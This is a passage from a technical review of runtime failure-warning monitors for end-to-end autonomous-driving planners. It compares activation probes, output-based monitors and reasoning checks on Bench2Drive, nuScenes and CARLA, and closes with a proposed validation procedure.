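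Hu and colleagues offer some support for the first explanation. In one example, UniAD's tracker missed two vehicles near a junction, but the planner's attention to the overhead map was strong at their locations. RiskMonitor reads the planning token before that attention step. Reading the token a few layers later might let the monitor catch more of these collisions, and this would be easy to test.

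The 40 UniAD collisions may also omit the worst cases. Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames because UniAD was tracking no vehicles in them, so the monitor lacked the tokens it needs. Many of those frames probably show empty streets, but some may show a vehicle that UniAD missed completely. In the braking test, the monitor could never raise an alarm on a frame in which UniAD was tracking no road users.

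## Structured Representation Probe: warnings on three driving models

RiskMonitor learned only from collisions, and it could not score a frame in which UniAD was tracking no road users. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) remove both limits in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor, the Structured Representation Probe, also learns from red-light violations, missed stop signs and departures from the route. It can score an empty street because it reads a planner's vectors for the car itself and the road, as well as those for other road users.

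### One direction for each kind of vector

The probe takes three groups of vectors from a frozen planner. Road-user vectors describe nearby vehicles and pedestrians, ego vectors describe the car's own motion and intended path, and map vectors describe lanes, junctions and stop lines. For each group, training finds one linear direction, which is a list of weights as long as the vectors in that group. The probe rescales a vector x from group s and gives it the score

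ℓ = wₛ · x + bₛ,

where wₛ is the group's direction and bₛ is a constant.

A frame can contain a hundred or more of these vectors, but the car needs a single risk estimate. The probe combines the N scores from all three groups by log-mean-exp pooling:

g = τ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ/τ)], and risk = σ(g),

where σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature τ sets how much the highest scores count. The result approaches the maximum when τ is close to zero and the mean when τ is very large. Liang and colleagues used τ = 1.

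In an invented example, nine vectors score −3 and one scores 3. The mean is −2.4, which gives a risk of 0.08. The maximum is 3, which gives 0.95. The log-mean-exp is the logarithm of (9e⁻³ + e³)/10 = 2.05, or 0.72, which gives 0.67. The table adds three more cases and shows the results when the formula omits the division by N.

| Scores | Mean | Maximum | Log-mean-exp | Without dividing by N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
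| Ten at −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Nine at −3, one at 3 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 100 at −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 99 at −3, one at 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The mean of the vectors' scores barely reflects a single dangerous vector, and the maximum depends entirely on the highest score, even if that score is a mistake. Log-mean-exp divides by the number of vectors so that a crowded but safe scene doesn't look dangerous. The risk still falls as the number of vectors grows, so the same dangerous vector gives a risk of 0.67 among ten vectors and only 0.20 among 100.

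Pooling also determines how much each vector influences training. With the mean, each of the ten vectors in the example contributes a tenth of every correction to the weights, whereas with log-mean-exp the high-scoring vector contributes about 98%.

The choice of pooling method made little difference. On the planner DriveTransformer, mean pooling gave an average precision of 0.251 and log-mean-exp gave 0.261. A probe trained with mean pooling can probably compensate by giving dangerous vectors more extreme scores.

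### Labels from the planner's own failures

Liang and colleagues ran each planner on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator, and recorded its vectors and failures. A frame counts as a failure frame if the car collides, runs a red light or stop sign, or leaves its route at that step or within the next 40 simulator steps (two seconds).

This label doesn't require an expert to compare the planner with. It is also based on what happened when the planner controlled the car, whereas RiskMonitor's training label compared a plan with recorded traffic that could not react. However, every planner needs its own test drives and its own probe. The label also covers events of very different severity, from hitting a pedestrian to missing a turn.

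The two-second limit is a hard cutoff. If the car hits a parked van ten seconds into a drive, the frames from 8 seconds onwards count as failures and all earlier ones count as safe. An alarm that starts at 7.5 seconds and stays on produces ten false-positive frames, although the extra half-second would help a fallback.

The training also uses three auxiliary heads, small extra outputs that predict collisions with moving road users, collisions with fixed objects, and rule violations. The probe pools each of the three groups of vectors separately, and each head predicts its kind of failure from a weighted sum of the three pooled scores. The heads' average penalty counts half as much as the main penalty. While the car drives, only the overall score can raise an alarm.

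The heads had a larger effect than the pooling method. Without the heads, average precision on DriveTransformer fell from 0.261 to 0.224, and the share of failures with a warning fell from 49.7% to 42.4%. One likely reason is that the heads give every group a direct role in training. The overall score weights each group by its number of vectors, so a small group has little influence on it unless the group's scores are high.

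### Results on Bench2Drive

Liang and colleagues trained the probes on 132 routes, used 44 more to choose settings, and tested them on the remaining 44. The planners were UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer, a 2025 design in which road-user, map and planning vectors exchange information throughout the network.

The table compares the probe with temporal consistency, which measures how much the planner's recent paths and controls have been changing and had the best AUROC of the three baselines. The last three columns use thresholds at which at most 5% of safe frames raise an alarm. A failure counts as warned if at least one alarm came in the two seconds before it, and missed failures count as zero in the average lead time.

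| Planner | Monitor | AUROC | Average precision | Failure frames caught | Failures with a warning | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 14.5% | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 0.261 | 30.0% | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 17.5% | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 0.339 | 43.9% | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
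| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 28.0% | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 0.320 | 55.9% | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

The probe ranked frames clearly better than temporal consistency, catching about twice as many failure frames at the same false-positive rate. But UniAD was the only planner on which it warned of more failures. The differences on the other two planners are negligible, because with 44 test routes and at most one counted failure per route, a single failure changes the result by at least two percentage points.

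Most of the probe's alarms would still be false. On DriveTransformer, one baseline that performed close to guessing (AUROC 0.496) had an average precision of 0.08, which suggests that about 8% of the frames were failure frames. If so, about a third of the probe's alarms were correct.

The average lead times count missed failures as zero. Dividing by the share of failures with a warning gives the average for the failures the probe caught, which is about 1.4 seconds on DriveTransformer, 1.6 on UniAD and 1.7 on VAD. These averages narrowly meet the timing condition for a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, which is 1.2 seconds plus any delay.

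The warnings tended to come earlier for fixed objects and rule violations than for collisions with moving road users. A guardrail or a red light is usually in view longer than a car that cuts in. DriveTransformer's auxiliary heads, each with its own threshold, warned of 86% of rule violations and 68% of collisions with fixed objects, but 55% of collisions with moving road users.

### One false frame per second

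At 20 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 5% means an average of one false frame per second of safe driving. The effect on a passenger depends on how these frames cluster. Sixty false frames in a minute could be 60 separate alarms, which would make the car undrivable, or a single three-second alarm, which might cause one unnecessary slowdown. Liang and colleagues do not report the number of separate alarms, although Xiong and colleagues did for RiskMonitor.

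Clustering also affects the share of failures with a warning. Suppose a useless monitor flags 5% of frames at random, independently of each other. The chance that it flags at least one of the 40 frames before a failure is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

This monitor would warn of more failures than the probe did on each of the three planners. Its average lead time would be 1.17 seconds, which is longer than the probe's on two of them. Real monitors do worse by this measure because their false alarms come in runs, which leave long stretches of driving without any alarm. The AUROC and the share of failure frames caught are therefore better evidence for the probe than its event recall or lead time. A fairer count of warnings would compare monitors at the same number of separate false alarms per hour.

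### Keeping the threshold fixed

Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds for the results table using the test routes themselves, picking those that caught the most failure frames within the 5% limit. The thresholds for RiskMonitor's event counts were also chosen using test routes.

In a second test, closer to real use, the team fixed each probe's threshold on the 44 routes reserved for choosing settings, then ran the planners on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 20 routes from CARLA Leaderboard 2.0. Neither the planners nor the probes received any further training.

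| Routes | Planner | False-positive rate | False frames per second | Failures with a warning | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 6.36% | 1.3 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
| New Bench2Drive | UniAD | 5.53% | 1.1 | 71.9% | 1.18 s |
| New Bench2Drive | VAD | 2.66% | 0.5 | 69.0% | 1.07 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 2.88% | 0.6 | 68.4% | 1.08 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | UniAD | 5.56% | 1.1 | 50.0% | 0.73 s |
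| Leaderboard 2.0 | VAD | 2.78% | 0.6 | 64.7% | 1.16 s |

The thresholds transferred fairly well, with no false-positive rate far above 5%. But DriveTransformer's rate was more than twice as high on one set of routes as on the other, so a threshold chosen in one place gives only a rough idea of how often alarms will sound elsewhere. The Leaderboard figures are also imprecise because they seem to be based on fewer than 20 failures per model. They match 13 of 19 failures for DriveTransformer, 9 of 18 for UniAD and 11 of 17 for VAD, which would mean that the planners failed on nearly every route.

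All of these routes are simulated in CARLA, and the study includes no real driving. Images from a real camera would change the planner's vectors much more than a new simulated route does.

The probe only recorded scores in these tests, and its alarms never triggered an intervention. The planners controlled the car, so their mistakes had consequences in the simulator, but the results don't show how many crashes a fallback would have prevented or caused. It is also unknown how the probe would behave after a takeover, because it was trained only on situations that the planner's own driving produced, and a fallback would bring the car into different ones.

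### The ego vectors matter most

Liang and colleagues retrained DriveTransformer's probe with different groups of vectors.

| Vectors used | AUROC | Average precision | Failures with a warning | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.833 | 0.261 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| Ego only | 0.795 | 0.245 | 49.5% | 0.70 s |
| Road users only | 0.812 | 0.239 | 39.4% | 0.56 s |
| Map only | 0.784 | 0.196 | 37.2% | 0.52 s |
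| All except ego | 0.784 | 0.229 | 31.0% | 0.50 s |

The probe gave as many warnings with the ego vectors alone as with all three groups together, and removing the ego vectors reduced performance the most. The road-user vectors had a slightly higher AUROC on their own, so they also contain useful information. Adding the map vectors to the road-user vectors made the probe worse, which suggests that small differences in this table are unreliable.

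The team also removed one group of vectors at a time from the trained probe, without retraining it, and tested it on the new Bench2Drive routes. Removing the ego vectors lowered average precision from 0.363 to 0.217. Removing the road-user vectors lowered it only to 0.336, and removing the map vectors hardly changed it.

This result complicates the case for activation monitors. The ego vectors describe the car's motion and intended path, and much of that information is also available from the speedometer and the planner's output. None of the three baselines was trained on the recorded failures, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe's advantage comes from reading activations. Advani and colleagues found that trained monitors that didn't read activations did at least as well on VAD.

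### Computing cost

The probe has about 2,300 adjustable weights for DriveTransformer and 800 for each of the other planners. The figure of 800 is consistent with three directions of 256 weights each (768 in total), plus a few weights for the auxiliary heads.

| Planner | Time to compute the score | Share of the planner's runtime | Implied planner runtime per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 6.47 ms | 2.67% | 0.24 s |
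| UniAD | 1.89 ms | 0.20% | 0.95 s |
| VAD | 3.37 ms | 1.58% | 0.21 s |

The implied runtimes matter more than the computation the probe adds. On the data-centre processor used for these measurements, UniAD would produce only about two sets of vectors in the two seconds before a failure, instead of 40. The published lead times are measured in simulator steps, so they don't include this delay.

### Driving models that reason in language

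Some newer driving models write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", before they plan a path. A monitor can check this text as well as the activations. Most of the 2026 studies use Alpamayo 1.5, an openly released 10-billion-parameter model from the same NVIDIA family as the system in the Mercedes CLA.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) read the model's activations on pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A linear probe on the visual activations detected the obstacle with an AUROC of 0.998, yet 58% of the planned paths ran into it. These are cognitive failures in Theodoridis and colleagues' sense. The plans mostly continued the car's recent speed. In ordinary driving clips, removing the record of past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times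 as much as blanking the cameras did.

The team then used such readouts to correct the plan instead of handing control to a fallback. One readout estimated whether an obstacle was present, another estimated its distance, and the system pushed the planned path towards a stop before the obstacle. At locations absent from the readouts' training data, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0% to 28.6% when the readouts used simple statistics pooled over all the visual vectors. Pooling discarded information needed to estimate distance, and the share fell to 11.7% when the readouts instead used an attention step that kept track of where in the image each vector came from.

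The readouts did not transfer to a second simulator, which renders scenes from real recordings. After retraining there, they could detect vehicles again but were still poor at telling a stopped car from a moving one. In the closed-loop tests, guidance cut collisions from 13 in 24 runs to none, but its correction was always active and used an accurate obstacle position, so those runs did not test the readouts as a monitor.

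Some monitors don't read activations. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared Alpamayo's stated reasoning with its planned path. They first judged 150 explanations by hand and found 50 unreliable, usually because the text described something that wasn't in the scene. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones.

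The best automatic check tested gave a large language model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. It found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. It was weaker as a safety monitor, flagging seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Speed is also a problem. Alpamayo can produce a new plan every tenth of a second, but one of the language models took 3.75 seconds to check a plan. A faster model kept up but raised 22 false alarms instead of four.

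Yu and colleagues also tried to reduce isolated false alarms by requiring two flagged plans in a row. This raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%. As in the tests of the Structured Representation Probe, the alarms never affected the driving.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested an alarm that triggers when the model's stated reasoning changes between a clean image and a disturbed copy. Under severe noise, it caught 63.3% of failures with a false-positive rate of 27.1%. A car on the road would have no clean image for this comparison. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a simpler output check for LMDrive, another language-driven model. The check switches controllers when the planned path conflicts with the navigation command.

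*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to change Alpamayo's driving. The monitor is a separate model that takes in the camera images and Alpamayo's unfinished explanation, and predicts whether the finished explanation will be correct. When it predicts an error, it influences the choice of the next words. It detected 86.4% of incorrect explanations, with a false-positive rate of 10.3%, but these figures rely on another AI model's judgment of which explanations were correct.

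On 300 difficult simulated clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Across all 888 clips, they fell only from 144 to 136, because they rose from 98 to 104 on the easier clips. The method also increased computing time by about 81%.

Checking or correcting the text helps only to the extent that the text influences the plan, and the evidence on this conflicts. Karnik and colleagues found that their corrections led to more statements about braking and less excess speed. But when Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways 8 metres ahead of the car, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%. The planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres, so a monitor that checked only the explanation would have missed the problem.

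## An audit: does access to activations improve the warning?

Tests of RiskMonitor and the Structured Representation Probe showed that a planner's activations can help predict its failures. But a monitor might do just as well with the car's speed and planned path, which engineers can read without access to the network's inner layers. Advani and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on VAD and on LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. Activations predicted errors in both networks, but they brought no measurable improvement when a monitor already had the network's outputs and, for VAD, the car's state.

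### Novelty, accuracy and added value

Advani and colleagues asked three questions about each network. First, do errors coincide with unusual activations? To test this, they reduced the activations to fewer numbers, fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training frames, and scored each new frame by how improbable it was under that mixture. Second, can a small network trained on failure labels predict errors from the activations alone? Third, do activations improve a monitor that already has the other available information?

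A probe can be accurate and still not improve the warning. Suppose a planner fails mostly at high speed, and its activations encode the speed. A probe will predict the failures well, but so will the measured speed alone. A weak probe, however, is valuable if it catches failures that every other monitor misses.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they consider adding a new predictive marker to established ones. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* explains that they should compare the established markers with those same markers plus the new one, rather than with the new one alone.

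### The matched test on VAD

The VAD tests used recorded drives from nuScenes. For each frame, the baseline monitor received 24 numbers: three for the driving command (left, right or straight on), nine for the car's state, and twelve for the six waypoints of the planned path. This baseline is called the output monitor below, although it also reads the car's state. The combined monitor received the same 24 numbers plus the 512 numbers in VAD's planning vector.

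Both monitors were small networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Advani and colleagues trained them the same way and scored them on the same validation frames, 5,119 of which were followed by a full three seconds of recording. They resampled whole scenes to estimate how much the difference between the monitors' scores might vary by chance.

The table gives AUROC, with average precision in brackets. Path error is the average distance between the planned waypoints and the human driver's.

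| Failure | Planning vector | Output monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error above 2 m, or a new collision | 0.844 (0.712) | 0.900 (0.839) | 0.890 (0.823) |
| Path error above 2 m | 0.868 (0.724) | 0.924 (0.855) | 0.917 (0.839) |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human's path | 0.875 (0.763) | 0.909 (0.827) | 0.903 (0.819) |
| Heading more than 10° off | 0.910 (0.622) | 0.922 (0.691) | 0.925 (0.685) |
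| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 (0.365) | 0.818 (0.454) | 0.802 (0.422) |
| Within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 (0.226) | 0.703 (0.229) | not in the results table |

Adding the planning vector usually lowered the scores slightly, and the one gain in AUROC, for heading, was small enough to be due to chance. Extra inputs can't remove information, so the scores probably fell because it is harder to learn from 536 numbers than from 24.

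Under the first definition, 1,606 of the 5,119 frames were failures. If each monitor sets aside the fifth of the frames it rates riskiest (about 1,024), the published failure rates imply that the planning-vector monitor catches about 787 failures, the output monitor about 908 and the combined monitor about 885.

The output monitor outperformed the planning vector only when it used all of its inputs. Under the first definition, its AUROC was 0.753 with only the car's state and the command, and 0.815 with only the path and the command, both below the planning vector's 0.844. A study that used either of these weaker baselines would have concluded that activations give the better warning.

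One objection is that the first four definitions compare the planned path with a human's, and the output monitor receives the planned path. The other two avoid this problem because their labels depend on road boundaries and the true future positions of other road users, neither of which the output monitor receives. The output monitor still predicted boundary contact, which occurred in 15.26% of frames, better than the planning vector did, and adding the vector didn't help. For distance to road users, the two monitors performed almost equally well, but the table has no combined result, so we can't tell whether they caught the same frames.

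An output monitor is also easier to maintain, because a waypoint remains a position in metres after engineers retrain the planner.

### What the car's speed already reveals

Most of VAD's path error comes from errors in speed or timing. Three seconds ahead, the planned position was more than 1 m too far forward or back in 79.2% of the frames tested, and more than 1 m off to the side in 31.5%.

This makes the current speed a powerful predictor. If a plan is 10% too fast throughout, the error at time t is 0.1 × v × t, where v is the current speed. The six waypoints lie 1.75 seconds ahead on average, so the path error is 0.175 × v. At 50 km/h that is 2.4 metres, which counts as a failure, while at 30 km/h it is 1.5 metres, which doesn't. A monitor could separate these cases using speed alone.

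VAD relies heavily on speed. When Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) set its speed input to zero in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, its average path error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the same change cut its driving score from 44 to 15. They trace this to VAD's design, which mixes the car's state into the overhead map early. The planning vector therefore probably repeats much of what the nine state numbers contain, which would explain why it adds so little to them. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that, across planners tested on nuScenes, the car's speed, acceleration and heading largely determine the planned path when the planner receives them.

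Testing on recordings may also overstate how well the output monitor works, as it may have for Hecker's failure predictor, because the car's state reflects a human's driving. But VAD's activations also depend on the car's state, so it isn't clear which monitor's performance would drop more if VAD were driving.

### The turning confound

A monitor can score well at predicting heading errors just by recognising a turn, because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. The driving command alone, which only indicates whether the route goes left, right or straight on, reached an AUROC of 0.795. The planning vector reached 0.910 and the output monitor 0.922, but within sharp curves, where heading errors are most common, every monitor was close to chance.

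An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a test has 800 straight frames with 16 failures, and 200 turning frames with 80. A monitor flags every turning frame and no others. It catches 80 of the 96 failures and raises false alarms on 120 of the 904 safe frames, so its AUROC is

(1 + 80/96 − 120/904) / 2 = 0.85.

The monitor does no better than chance within turns or on straight roads. A car that used it would hand control to the fallback at every corner, and 60% of the flagged frames would be false alarms.

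The same problem affects sideways errors to a lesser extent. These errors occurred in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on sharply curved ones. On sharp curves, the best monitor's AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.909 over all frames. This weakness can be hard to see in overall nuScenes results because about 75% of the dataset is straight driving, as Tang and colleagues note.

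The confound lowers the value of both kinds of monitor, so it is no reason to prefer activations. It also makes the high AUROCs in the table poor estimates of how well any of these monitors would tell dangerous turns from safe ones.

### Novelty scores and lane maps

On VAD, novelty scores were almost useless. Under the first failure definition, their AUROC was 0.500 for front-camera activations and 0.526 for the overhead map. This agrees with the objection to the Udacity monitors that unusual scenes are not necessarily the ones a policy gets wrong.

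This was a harsh test of novelty scores, though. Advani and colleagues averaged each feature over the whole image or map, which discards its location. They kept some location information for LaneSegNet, and novelty worked better there. They also gave no novelty score for VAD's planning vector, the activations that worked best with a trained probe.

LaneSegNet outputs lane centrelines and boundaries. Advani and colleagues matched its predicted lanes to the real ones, measured the average gap between matched lines, and counted a frame as a failure if the gap exceeded 0.5 metres. The output monitor used 167 numbers describing the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and distance from possible duplicates. The results cover 4,439 frames.

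| What the monitor reads | Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera activations | Novelty | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Overhead-map activations | Novelty | 0.729 | 0.666 |
| Both kinds of activations | Trained probe | 0.780 | 0.761 |
| Predicted lanes | Trained monitor | 0.825 | 0.792 |
| Predicted lanes and activations | Trained monitor | 0.811 | 0.782 |

Here too, activations predicted errors but didn't improve on the outputs. Adding them changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.008. When Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random starting points, the average change was +0.006 (−0.016 to 0.027).

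They also trained the two monitors separately and combined their scores, so that the many activations couldn't swamp the output features during training. This raised the AUROC by 0.007 (−0.002 to 0.015). When the combined monitor set aside the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.78% of the remaining frames were failures, compared with 32.86% for the output monitor alone.

### What the comparison leaves open

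The LaneSegNet label does not count lanes that the network missed or invented, and it excludes frames where no predicted lane matched a real one. A missed lane leaves no line for an output monitor to examine, so it is one of the failures that activations might help detect. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether activations help with missed lanes, which is an important reason for reading them.

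The probes were also small and may have missed information that a better probe would find. Their training data could have made this worse, because Advani and colleagues fitted the VAD monitors on nuScenes training scenes that VAD had also learned from. If VAD's activations differ on unfamiliar drives, as Xiong and colleagues found with UniAD, a monitor with 512 extra inputs has more opportunity to learn patterns that don't carry over. A separate training set, like the one Hecker and colleagues used, would test this.

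AUROC is also insensitive to small improvements. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, point out that a useful new marker may barely raise AUROC when the existing model already scores highly. The output monitor's AUROC of 0.924 for path error leaves little room for improvement. Still, the LaneSegNet intervals rule out an increase of more than about 0.03, and the counts of failures caught on VAD show no practical benefit either.

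The audit's largest gap is that it tested only two networks, both on recorded drives. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that distance to road users and boundary contact are stand-ins for what would happen if the planner controlled the car. They claim only that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish the value of reading activations, and their results support that well.

### How the favourable studies fit in

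The Structured Representation Probe's labels came from failures that happened while the planners were driving, and the audit had no such labels. But *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* includes no trained monitor without activations, so the probe's lead doesn't show whether activations improve the warning, and it doesn't contradict the audit. Testing that would require training a monitor on the car's state, command and planned path, using the same 132 routes and labels, and then adding the activations.

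RiskMonitor's main ablation adds geometry to tokens, the reverse of the audit's approach. The large improvement fits the audit's finding that outputs contain a great deal of information about failures, but it does not show whether a monitor with the geometry still needs the tokens.

Xiong and colleagues' appendices also contain no trained monitor that uses geometry alone, only formulas applied to the planner's predictions. One formula treats each road user's six predicted paths as a distribution of possible positions and takes the highest density at any of the car's waypoints. On UniAD it had an AUROC of 0.79 and an average precision of 0.23, compared with 0.90 and 0.62 for RiskMonitor-G. The formula uses much of the same geometry but isn't trained on collisions, so the difference could come from training as easily as from tokens.

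In one comparison, Xiong and colleagues tested whether reading more of the activations improves the warning. A monitor that read only VAD's planning token had an AUROC of 0.77, while RiskMonitor-T, which also reads the road users' tokens, reached 0.85. The improvement was statistically significant on three of the four planners, but not on UniAD.

This result seems to conflict with the audit. Both teams used VAD's road-user activations on nuScenes to predict when its path would come too close to someone, but Advani and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.697. Their monitor read the 32 most confident road-user vectors, while RiskMonitor-T read 100. They also counted any planned position within 1 metre of a road user as too close, which flagged 12.78% of frames, whereas Xiong's enlarged boxes flagged 7.69%, and closer encounters may be easier to predict. Even so, the size of the gap suggests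 that the audit's monitor missed useful information in the vectors.

The audit's output monitor could also have been stronger. It received only the car's own path, although VAD outputs predictions of where other road users will go as well. So for collisions, neither team has run the decisive comparison, between a trained monitor that receives all of the planner's outputs and the same monitor with the tokens added.

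The best evidence that activations can add useful information comes from Cercola and colleagues' tests of Alpamayo. Their probe detected obstacles almost perfectly in pairs of scenes that were identical except for the obstacle. A monitor given only the car's state and a path continuing straight ahead would have had little information to tell those scenes apart. But they didn't train such a monitor, and detecting an obstacle isn't the same as predicting which plans will hit it.

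### A validation procedure

Advani and colleagues recommend using strong baselines, testing added value directly, and defining failure in several ways. The procedure below extends their advice to data splits and closed-loop driving.

1. Divide the drives into four sets: one to train the policy, one to train the monitors, one to choose thresholds and one for the final test. Keep every frame of a drive in the same set, and keep the sets geographically apart. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), 79.4% of nuScenes validation samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. Its alternative split lowers this to 0.9%, and some mapping networks lost more than 45 points of accuracy on splits without the overlap. A planner trained on the original split would have to be retrained.

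2. Define failures before training the monitors. Use events such as collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, and add near misses if collisions are too rare. At least one label should depend on something the outputs don't contain, such as a collision with an object the policy never detected. Report the share of failure frames and the time window. When Liang and colleagues lengthened the evaluation window for the same DriveTransformer probe from one second to three, average precision rose from 0.176 to 0.315 while AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.803.

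3. Train several monitors without activations. Start with the driving command alone, then add the car's state, and finally add every output, including the predicted paths of other road users. Spend as much effort on tuning these monitors as on the one that reads activations.

4. Add the activations to the strongest of these monitors. Use the same frames and training method, and repeat the training from several random starting points. Also try combining the scores of two separately trained monitors, in case the extra inputs make a single one harder to train.

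5. Calculate the difference between the two monitors on many resampled versions of the test set, drawing whole drives each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Enserro and Miller found this kind of interval the most reliable in simulations. They warn against the DeLong test, a common way to compare two AUROCs, when one model contains all the inputs of the other. Decide in advance what gain would justify the added complexity, for example five more failures caught out of every 100 at the same number of false alarms per hour. If the interval includes both zero and that gain, the test was too small to decide.

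6. Repeat the comparison separately for straight roads, gentle bends and sharp turns, and for different speeds. In a simulator, also run pairs of scenes that are identical except for one hazard. An advantage that disappears within every group came from recognising the type of driving.

7. Let both monitors trigger the same fallback in closed loop, with their thresholds fixed beforehand at equal false-alarm rates. Run them on the same routes with the same random seeds. Add a control in which the fallback takes over at random times for the same total share of the drive. Count collisions, unnecessary takeovers and completed routes.

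Closed-loop tests also need to include uneventful driving. Bench2Drive builds each of its 220 routes around one unusual situation, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes, so false-alarm rates measured on it may not apply to an ordinary commute. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing planners on both real recordings and a simulator in which other traffic reacts, and the same combination suits monitors.

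Even 220 routes may not be enough to separate two good monitors, because only the routes on which their results differ help to rank them. Suppose there are 20 routes on which only one monitor prevents a crash. If the monitor with activations prevents 13 of those crashes and the other prevents 7, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 26% of the time. That figure would fall to 4% if the monitor with activations prevented 15 of the 20.
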